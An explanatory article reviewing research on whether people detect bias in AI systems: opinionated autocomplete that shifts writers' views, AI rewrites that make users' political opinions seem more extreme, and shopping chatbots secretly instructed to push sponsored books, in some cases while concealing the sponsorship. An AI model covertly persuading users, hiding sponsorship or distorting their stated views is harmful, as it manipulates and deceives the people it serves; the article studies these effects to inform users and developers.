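Someone who writes with autocomplete sees many suggestions in a few minutes, so she is more likely to spot a pattern than someone who asks a chatbot a single question. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied whether writers notice when the suggestions favour one side, and whether the suggestions change their minds.

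In one experiment, 1,506 American adults were asked to reply to a post on an imitation of Reddit with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant that suggested more text about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and they could accept its suggestions word by word with the tab key. The suggestions favoured social media for 508 participants and opposed it for 491.

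The assistant ran on GPT-3, a now very old model. The researchers put a hidden instruction before each participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. The suggestions still supported the other side when participants argued strongly for it, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence.

The bias was fairly easy to see. Human judges rated 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions as supporting its assigned side and 8% as balanced. When the model completed a sentence that the participant had begun, 62% of the suggestions supported that side. By the formula from the opening section, about 13 full sentences are enough to tell an 86% lean from an even split, though a single complaint about social media doesn't show that an assistant is biased. The customer with the vacuum cleaners needed 194 answers.

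### What the suggestions changed

The judges also labelled the sentences in the finished posts. Participants who wrote alone criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely as this control group to argue for the assistant's side.

Some participants were probably just saving effort. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved further towards the assistant's side than those who took four to six minutes (0.38 against 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). But most people didn't simply copy the assistant's suggestions. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

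In a survey after the task, 45% of participants whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small.

Participants then said whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Of those who shared the assistant's opinion, 10% said the suggestions were not, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still said the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

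A writer who shares the assistant's opinion sees little sign of its bias. Autocomplete is supposed to predict what she was going to write, so if she is criticising social media and it suggests another criticism, it seems to be working properly. An assistant that followed every writer's opinion would give her much the same suggestions. Only a writer who disagrees with the assistant gets suggestions that don't fit what she is writing.

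Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced the answers a little. Some of the people it had persuaded probably said they had agreed with it all along. If so, the 30% describes those who were hardest to persuade, and the figure for everyone who started out disagreeing could be different.

Most participants also denied that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared its opinion thought it had, compared with about 20% of those who didn't share it. The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. This is probably right about the posts, where the effect was large, but many people who denied a change of opinion may have been correct. A rise from 35% to 45% could come from as few as one participant in ten answering differently,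 and the experiment can't show which ones did.

### Five more issues and a warning

Four of the five researchers took part in a larger project on other issues. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, report two experiments with 2,582 participants altogether. They preregistered both, which means that they filed their plans before collecting data. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the designs:

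| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Issues | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms, fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| When participants gave their opinions | After writing | Weeks before writing, and after |
| What else the researchers tested | Reading the arguments as a list | A warning before writing, or a debriefing after |

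Both experiments also had a control group that wrote without an assistant. In the first, people with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group did. The assistant's arguments had less effect on people who read them as a list before writing. In the second, people with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, which was liberal on some issues and conservative on others, while the control group didn't move.

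The suggestions could openly take a side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Yet Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations", and roughly three quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

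Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team expected a warning to help, because most people hadn't recognised the bias and similar measures had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, some participants read a warning before they wrote, and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. If participants read and believed what the researchers told them, they knew about the bias and still didn't resist it.

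Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would have led people to look for false statements. But the paper's abstract describes a warning about bias, and Naaman told Scientific American that "we told people before, and after, to be careful" because the AI was biased. With suggestions as one-sided as the one about the death penalty, a writer warned about bias could easily have worked out which side the assistant favoured.

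Warnings may still help despite this result. The experiment split 1,097 people into at least four groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, though probably not a large one. Warnings have also reduced persuasion in some experiments with politically slanted chatbots. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning only works if it appears next to the suggestions while people read them.

### What "reasonable and balanced" measures

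The three quarters of participants who seemed to miss an obvious bias may have noticed it, because the question asked whether the suggestions were both reasonable and balanced, and a person can think that suggestions are one-sided but reasonable. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similar assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions, explaining that "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" This person had clearly noticed the negativity, but might well have agreed that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

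The answers may also reflect persuasion. If an assistant's suggestions convince someone that social media does more harm than good, a list of mostly harms will seem about right to her afterwards, because the suggestions have changed the view she judges them by.

The larger problem is that Jakesch and colleagues gave nobody an even-handed assistant, so their experiment can't show how often people would call a balanced one biased. People who dislike autocomplete, or who got clumsy suggestions, might call any assistant unbalanced, so some of the 30% may not have detected the bias. The researchers also didn't ask which side the assistant favoured, so the figures don't measure whether people who noticed a bias could identify its direction.

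Some people can identify the bias. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues remarked on how positive the suggestions were, called them "skewed in its agenda" and resolved not to use them. But this writer then argued against the suggestions, so the assistant still influenced what the post was about.

### How suggestions might change opinions

One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by asking people to write essays in favour of positions they reject. They have traditionally attributed the change in opinion to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against them. A writer can relieve it by moving her opinion closer to her essay. If that is right, people who feel free to refuse should change their opinions more than people who are following instructions, because they can't blame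 the instructions for what they wrote.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Emphasising people's freedom to refuse made no significant difference. But people who argued against their own views ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. So writing an argument seems to affect the writer's opinion, though dissonance may not be the reason. Williams-Ceci mentions two other possible explanations, that people infer their opinions from what they have written and that writing about one side makes its arguments come to mind more easily. She says her team's experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

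The list's weaker effect fits this explanation, since people who read it got the arguments without an assistant helping to write them into their essays. But they also saw the list earlier and could skim it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while people were trying to think.

The shift doesn't seem to depend on copying the assistant's words. It also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants with an assistant who accepted none of its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less from it, so this group wasn't random, but that should have made them look less persuaded than they were.

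Another explanation is that the suggestions crowd out other thoughts. Writers pause to think of what comes next, and a suggestion appears during the pause. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Instead of working out what she thinks about social media, the writer decides whether she agrees with the sentence on the screen, which takes less effort than composing her own.

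Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on their posts, and a suggestion was on the screen for about 110 of those seconds. They covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. Each additional suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished post, and with about two more words that participants typed themselves.

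Those last figures overstate the assistant's influence if writers got more suggestions about addiction because they had already mentioned it. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. The suggestions must have caused at least some of that difference.

Crowding out would explain why people feel in control. One interviewee denied being influenced because they had rejected some of the suggestions. Writers could reject any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ones appeared or notice the absence of an argument they would have thought of on their own. Crowding out might also explain why the warning failed, because knowing that an assistant is biased doesn't bring back the thoughts it displaced. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own ideas before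 asking AI for help. That sounds sensible, though none of these experiments tested it.

The two explanations are compatible. The suggestions may determine which arguments a writer considers, and writing about those arguments with examples from her own life may then make them more convincing to her.

### Weaker leans in ordinary products

All these researchers deliberately introduced the bias. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong one to find out what such assistants could do, and they expect the opinions in most real products to be less definite. A weaker bias will presumably change fewer minds but is also much harder to detect.

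If an assistant leaned a tenth as much as the one in the 2023 experiment, 53.6% of its full sentences would favour one side instead of 86%, and a writer would need to read about 1,500 of them to detect the lean instead of 13. If the effect on opinions also shrank to a tenth (which is a guess), the assistant would do a tenth of the harm, but finding the bias would take more than a hundred times as much reading. Researchers have the same difficulty, so it isn't surprising that they impose strong biases in their experiments. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, an experiment needs about 325 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one Jakesch and colleagues found, and over 32,000 to detect one a tenth of the size.

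A weak bias could still matter because millions of people use the same assistant every day. But these experiments measured opinions soon after a single session, so they can't show whether the effects add up or fade over many sessions.

There is some evidence on bias that researchers didn't write into the instructions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants, in which inline suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Their writing could change in this way without their opinions changing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about how AI help can also distort the political opinions that people express.

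Even a deliberate bias can be hard to see if it works through single words, because an evaluator who reads that a candidate is "decisive" has no reason to suspect the assistant of bias. The University of Chicago paper *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* describes an experiment in which 672 participants wrote hiring evaluations with an assistant meant to reduce gender bias. When its suggestions gave a female candidate stereotypically male traits, participants rated her as more competent and offered her a higher salary.

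## AI versions of people's own political opinions

Users can't know what a chatbot would have told someone else, but they do know their own political opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot to write up her opinion should therefore be better placed than anyone to notice if the result overstates it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg, Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield tested whether people correct what the AI gets wrong about their views. By comparing thousands of paragraphs, they found a bias the models already had, whereas the researchers who studied autocomplete had planted one.

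### Writers, models and readers

In the main study, which ran in June and July 2025, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions from a list of 100. One proposition was that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccination for all eligible citizens. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote its own version of the paragraph, working from the participant's rating, reasons or finished paragraph. Each participant got one paragraph each from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o.

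The researchers asked her to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected her opinion, and then to say which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each and rated them on 29 attributes, including the writer's political stance, confidence, anger, income and education. They didn't know who had written what, and nobody mentioned AI to them. On average, ten people rated each paragraph.

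The standard for comparison is therefore how a writer's own paragraph comes across to strangers. Röttger and colleagues also compared the readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and AI help made the impressions less accurate. This second comparison addresses the possible objection that people with strong opinions sometimes write timid paragraphs, so a more forceful AI version might be closer to the truth.

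### What the AI changed

When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Readers also thought they were richer, better educated and more likely to be white. These figures include the writers' edits, but the results were similar without them.

Because the AI paragraphs tend to be less angry than the writers' own, it may be harder to notice that they are also more extreme. A writer who worries about sounding extreme will probably look for heated language.

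A shift of 4.5 points is also small compared with the ordinary variation between paragraphs. For a later experiment, the researchers trained a model on readers' ratings of 6,756 paragraphs to predict where readers would place a new paragraph's stance, and its predictions were off by 6.15 points on average. Unlike the model, a writer can draw on her own opinion, but she still has to guess how strangers will interpret her paragraph.

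Suppose she could get ten strangers to rate both versions of everything she wrote, and the gap between the two versions varied with a standard deviation of 15 points (a guess). With the usual error rates, the number of pairs she would need is

n = ( (z₁ + z₂) × 15 / 4.5 )² = ( 2.802 × 15 / 4.5 )²

or 88 pairs. For the larger shift in confidence, 30 would be enough.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, suggests what such a change can look like in a single text. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all from 2021. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to fix only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait "until we can implement them efficiently". It also had an expert's comments on the essay, which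 may have encouraged bigger changes. The student could see both changes by comparing the two versions, but deleting one "perhaps" looks like tidying up. She would have to compare many other people's essays with their revisions to learn whether the model does it to everyone.

### More extreme, more neutral or more favourable

Other studies have found different leans. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the 27 who relied on it heavily than among people who wrote without it.

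The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the British result. The British writers always gave the model an opinion to express, whereas heavy users in the American study could leave the choice of position to the model. A model might well exaggerate a position the user supplies but avoid taking one when the user supplies none. People in the American study also chose how much to use the model, so those with no firm view on money and happiness may have relied on it more.

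Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether nine models favoured one side when asked to improve social media posts on contested topics. They used classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on five of six topics, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable only on atheism. This looks more like a general tendency to sound positive than support for a party.

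Exaggeration and one-sidedness need different tests. An assistant that exaggerates the views of people for and against gun control by the same amount makes everyone seem more extreme but favours neither side. One that makes every post a little friendlier to gun control makes opponents seem milder than they are. A writer who knew only that AI distorts opinions wouldn't know which distortion to look for.

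### Objecting to a distortion and accepting it

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how they felt about each kind of distortion. The writers were happiest for AI to make their writing seem clearer and more relevant, and least happy for it to make them seem more extreme or less open to changing their minds. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases.

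The researchers considered two explanations. The first is that writers might not notice the unwelcome distortions, or might not know that AI can cause them. The second is that writers might recognise the distortions but accept them because they want clearer prose.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, most of whom saw a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warning resembled the accuracy notices under chatbot answers but named specific distortions, such as AI's tendency to make your political opinion seem more extreme. One group read about the two distortions that earlier writers had minded least, another about the two they had minded most, and a third about all four. A control group saw no pop-up. None of the warnings significantly changed how often people edited or which version they preferred. The control group edited 23.1% of the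 AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain the preference for AI writing. That is reasonable, because these writers had just read that AI can distort. But a writer who believes the warning can still miss the distortion in a particular paragraph, for example because it argues for her own side in a calm voice. The study measured whether writers edited the text and what they preferred, and neither measure establishes whether they noticed anything wrong.

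The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Each group had between 154 and 185 writers, with three paragraphs per writer. By the two-group formula from the opening section, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in editing from 23% to about 31%. The actual rise would have to be larger, because the same writer probably makes similar decisions about all three paragraphs.

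### Whether people can find the distortion

Some evidence suggests that people overlook differences between AI text and their own writing even when they are trying to remove them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 81 people who edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, to match their own style. Editing made the texts more like the participants' own writing, as measured by a model that compares writing styles, but they still resembled AI writing more closely. Yet the participants considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as texts they had written alone.

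Participants may have overlooked traces of the AI's style, or the software may have detected features that they didn't care about. Baumler and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also had only two samples of each person's own writing, written for different tasks. Participants did remove dashes and words that people associate with AI, and they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts.

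Factual errors can be hard to catch too. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people edited AI drafts of audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what a video shows. Most people editing a cooking video restored a missing instruction. But when a draft said the wrong part of a neuron was circled, only two of 15 editors changed that description. An overstated opinion is probably more like the neuron error, because nothing is missing or looks wrong.

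Polished prose may also discourage editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know where abstracts came from thought the AI-written ones were closer to being ready for submission and intended to edit them less.

There is also evidence for the trade-off. The heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. This shows that people will knowingly give up some of their own voice, though that loss is probably easier to notice than an opinion that has shifted by a few points.

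Both explanations could be true of the same writer, who might knowingly give up some of her voice and unknowingly exaggerate her politics. To separate the two, researchers could ask writers, before they choose a version, to guess how extreme strangers would find each one. If a writer guessed correctly and still chose the AI paragraph, she would be accepting the distortion knowingly. The researchers could also show her readers' ratings of that paragraph, from which she would learn much more than from a general warning.

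The British writers were taking part in a study, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone with more to lose might scrutinise and edit the text more. The wedding-vow study had the same limitation, since nobody was going to read the vows aloud.

### Correcting the model instead

If writers don't remove the distortion, developers could try to prevent it. Röttger and colleagues tested two methods for preventing the effect on extremity, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The models worked only from bullet points, which had produced the largest effect in the main study. Without correction, the AI versions seemed 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own paragraphs.

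The simpler method was a 113-word prompt. It included a warning that AI help makes people's opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, along with instructions to preserve the writer's stance. The distortion fell to 6.2 points, but this drop could be due to chance (p = .08), and most of the distortion remained.

Similarly, Tsirtsis and colleagues told all their models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original posts, but the models still shifted the opinions in them. Other instructions did change the bias. When the researchers added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. They also tested the published instructions for a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok explain posts. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this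 to a single guideline. A model can follow an instruction to be more conservative without predicting how readers will interpret its text, but it would need to predict that to preserve a writer's stance exactly.

The more elaborate method, reranking, used predictions of how readers would react. Röttger and colleagues trained two models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100. The other used a writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph she had written herself. The AI then wrote ten paragraphs, and the system picked the one whose predicted distance from the middle of the scale was closest to the predicted distance for her own paragraph.

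The system penalised exaggeration more than moderation because more writers had objected to exaggeration. Each point of exaggeration added 0.688 to a candidate's penalty, and each point of moderation added 0.448. Suppose the prediction for a writer's own paragraph is 70, and two candidates score 73 and 66. Their penalties are 3 × 0.688 = 2.06 and 4 × 0.448 = 1.79, so the system picks the candidate that scored 66, even though 73 is closer to 70.

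Reranking cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then strictly preferred the AI paragraph only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without reranking. It also took away some of what writers liked about AI help, reducing the boost to how confident they seemed by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9%, and to how knowledgeable they seemed by 16.7%.

Extremity, confidence and clarity are hard to separate because readers tend to see them together. Across paragraphs, perceived extremity correlated at 0.60 with confidence and 0.52 with clarity. Removing "perhaps" from a sentence, for example, makes it clearer, more confident and more extreme.

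The drop in preference could mean that writers knowingly accept exaggeration in exchange for clarity, or that they notice the clarity but not the exaggeration. Either way, a company that made its assistant more faithful would risk making it less popular. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to make that change unless someone finds a way to keep the clarity.

### What the distortion does to readers

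Two more experiments tested whether the distortions affect how people treat a writer and her arguments. Both used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, 200 in which the AI version had changed readers' impressions the most and 200 in which it had changed them the least. The researchers excluded pairs in which the writer had preferred her own paragraph.

In one experiment, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph and decided how much to give to its author. They understood that the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so readers who trusted the author should give more. In fact, the researchers paid back one and a half times whatever readers gave. In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it, with an unrelated text on a topic such as coral reefs for comparison. Readers trusted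 AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted the writers' opinions more.

Readers may have trusted the more distorted versions because they were better written, rather than because they exaggerated the writer's opinion. Distortion was measured as the average change across 20 attributes, including clarity and knowledge, so the pairs with the most distortion may include many clumsy paragraphs that the AI greatly improved. Either way, the version that misrepresents the writer most also tends to work best.

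Small shifts in many people's posts could also add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of what she originally thought and what she reads from others. Their version has an AI edit the posts in between. Take a made-up network where everyone starts at 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. A post that would have expressed 0.5 now expresses 0.53. If λ is the weight that people give to their original opinion, everyone's opinion x settles where

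x = λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × (0.9x + 0.08)

With stubborn people (λ = 0.5), x comes to 0.527, so opinions move about as far as one edit moved one post. With easily influenced people (λ = 0.1), x comes to 0.642, so opinions move nearly five times as far. By then the AI changes each post by only 0.016, about half as much as at the start, because people already think most of what it would have added. Someone who only then started comparing drafts with edited posts would find the bias harder to detect than at the start.

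## Shopping chatbots that favour sponsored products

The AI paragraphs in the British study exaggerated people's opinions, though nobody had asked for exaggeration. In shopping, a company may bias its chatbot on purpose, because manufacturers will pay for recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer customers towards sponsored products and whether the customers notice.

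### A bookshop with random sponsors

The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, which they would receive after the study. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored, though no publisher had paid.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. People unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, which gives an exact baseline.

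One group used a search page. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each request, the chatbot found five matching books, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row.

| Condition | Promotion | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Two sponsored books at the top of every ten results | 22.4% |
| Placement in chat | Sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
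| Persuasion | Hidden instructions to push the sponsored book strongly | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same push, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | Hidden instructions to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion | 40.7% |

The search result is close enough to 20% that it could be chance, and placement in chat was not significantly better than search. So talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told it to persuade. The five models were about equally persuasive.

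### What a customer could see in one answer

An attentive reader could have seen the persuasion in a single answer, because it showed the five descriptions side by side. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot used superlatives or emotional language more often for sponsored books than for the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. It also wrote 67 more words about sponsored books on average. It was more likely to connect them to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and to attach caveats to the other books (by 55 points).

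Checking facts would rarely have helped participants notice the bias, because demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online.

A reader could see that the chatbot favoured one book without seeing anything wrong. An honest bookseller also talks longest about the book she thinks will suit you, and warns you that another starts slowly. To tell sponsored favouritism from honest advice, the reader would have to know what the chatbot would have said if a different book had been sponsored.

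Concealed persuasion was harder to see. The gap in caveats fell from 55 points to 38, and the gap in appeals to the reader's tastes fell from 65 to 33. The instructions also asked for descriptions of similar length, but the sponsored ones were still 29 words longer. With placement alone, the descriptions were neutral and only the order was biased. This is closest to the vacuum cleaner case, since nothing in an answer shows why one book comes first.

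Caveats about other books may influence customers more than praise for sponsored ones. Conversations in which the chatbot added more caveats to the other books, or described them more flatly, were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. Still, a customer wary of advertising probably looks for hype, and a caveat about a rival book seems honest.

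### Taking the detection score apart

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought were favoured from a list of everything they had seen. Each person's detection score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Under persuasion, the average score was 17.9%. That could mean that most people noticed a bias but picked the wrong books, or that few people noticed anything. The two parts have to be separated to find out:

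| Condition | Noticed bias | Correct picks among those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Placement in chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score is roughly the product of the other two columns (under persuasion, 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179). Most people did not notice that the chatbot was promoting something, but those who did could usually identify what it was promoting.

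Many of the people who noticed no bias were still swayed by it. Without promotion, 20% would have chosen a sponsored book, so persuasion changed the choices of at least 41 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 noticed any bias. Even if all 22 were among those persuaded, at least another 19 were persuaded and reported no bias.

No group used an unbiased shop, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The closest substitute is the search group, where about 12% of members reported bias, though their picks were hardly better than the 20% they would have got by guessing. If about that share of people report bias when there is almost nothing to see, persuasion itself raised the share who noticed bias by only 11 or 12 percentage points.

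The 80% figure probably overstates people's ability to identify a bias. They chose from a list, and a person who picked one sponsored book and overlooked three others still scored 100%. The 90 people who noticed may also have had the conversations with the most blatant bias, so the rest might have done worse if the researchers had asked them.

On the other hand, the question may have missed people who noticed the promotion but wouldn't call it bias. In the labelled condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, then saw "Sponsored" next to those books, yet only 39.9% said they had noticed bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may think labelled advertising is fair. The survey asked only those who said yes to pick out books, so the score of 35.1% doesn't show how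 many people could have identified a sponsored one. Asking everyone which books the chatbot had promoted would have shown this.

### Labels and second thoughts

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without the labels and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels may help somewhat. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. As with the writing assistants, telling people about the bias clearly didn't remove its influence.

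Choosing a labelled book wasn't necessarily a mistake, because it matched the request about as well as the others did and the participant wasn't paying for it. A participant could notice the label, decide that the promotion didn't matter, and take the book because they liked the description. The chatbot sometimes encouraged this by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The researchers then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the chat placement group, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

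Those 5 points look larger when compared only with the people who had a book to give up. In the persuasion group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five others switched from the dollar to the book. In the labelled group, 23 of 155 gave up their book, although they had already seen labels showing which books were sponsored. They seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

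Salvi and colleagues conclude that the people the chatbot persuaded were really convinced, because they kept their books as often as anyone else. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book. They can't have cared very much which book they chose, which would have made them easy to steer. A customer spending $400 of her own money on a vacuum cleaner might resist more.

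### Noticing products but not advertising

A chatbot can also insert an advertisement into an answer about something else. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that did this and gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones.

Their system assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics and guessed the user's interests, personality and demographics from their messages. It then drew one of ten products for that topic, imitating the auctions that sell ad space on websites, and instructed the model to work the product into its answers. The product changed when the topic did, for example when a user went from planning a trip to Seoul to asking how semiconductors work.

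Even with a disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no advertisements. Tang and colleagues report that people generally noticed the products but didn't necessarily think of them as advertising. A chatbot without sponsors also names hotels and brands when someone asks for help with a trip, so participants could not see from a single answer why a product was mentioned.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. They found the advertising manipulative and intrusive only after someone told them about it.

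Very few people clicked on the disclosure in the bottom right corner of the page. Several asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead, which works only if the chatbot answers honestly. In the bookshop experiment, the hidden instructions for unlabelled persuasion told the models never to disclose that a book was sponsored.

### Positive summaries without a sponsor

Shopping advice can be biased even if nobody pays for it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that language models' summaries of product reviews changed the sentiment of the originals in 26.5% of cases. The models tended to leave out nuances that came later in a text.

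The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original. (The university describes this as "32% more likely", but it is 32 percentage points, or about 62% more likely.)

The researchers deliberately chose examples whose framing had changed drastically, so the 32-point rise in purchases is not the effect of an average summary. If only the 26.5% of summaries that changed sentiment had any effect, and each raised purchases by 32 points, the average across all summaries would be about 8 points. The models were also small or old. The largest open model was Gemma 3 27B, and the only closed one was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

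A customer who had both the reviews and the summary could see that a complaint about the battery had disappeared. But people read summaries to avoid reading the reviews, so she would normally see only a favourable summary of a product that some buyers did like. A "Sponsored" label wouldn't help either, because there is no sponsor to disclose. UC San Diego reports that the team tried 18 ways of reducing the models' faults and found none that worked in every case.

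### Advertising in ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, as Geo News reported in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

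OpenAI promises on its page *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and are always clearly labelled and visually separate from the answers. At launch, they could appear below an answer, according to TechInformed. This is much more like advertising on a search page than like the persuasive chatbot in the bookshop.

A user can recognise such an advertisement in a single answer if she notices the label. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the label has become less conspicuous. Early advertisements appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but the latest format has no box and the label is off to one side. OpenAI told the magazine that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

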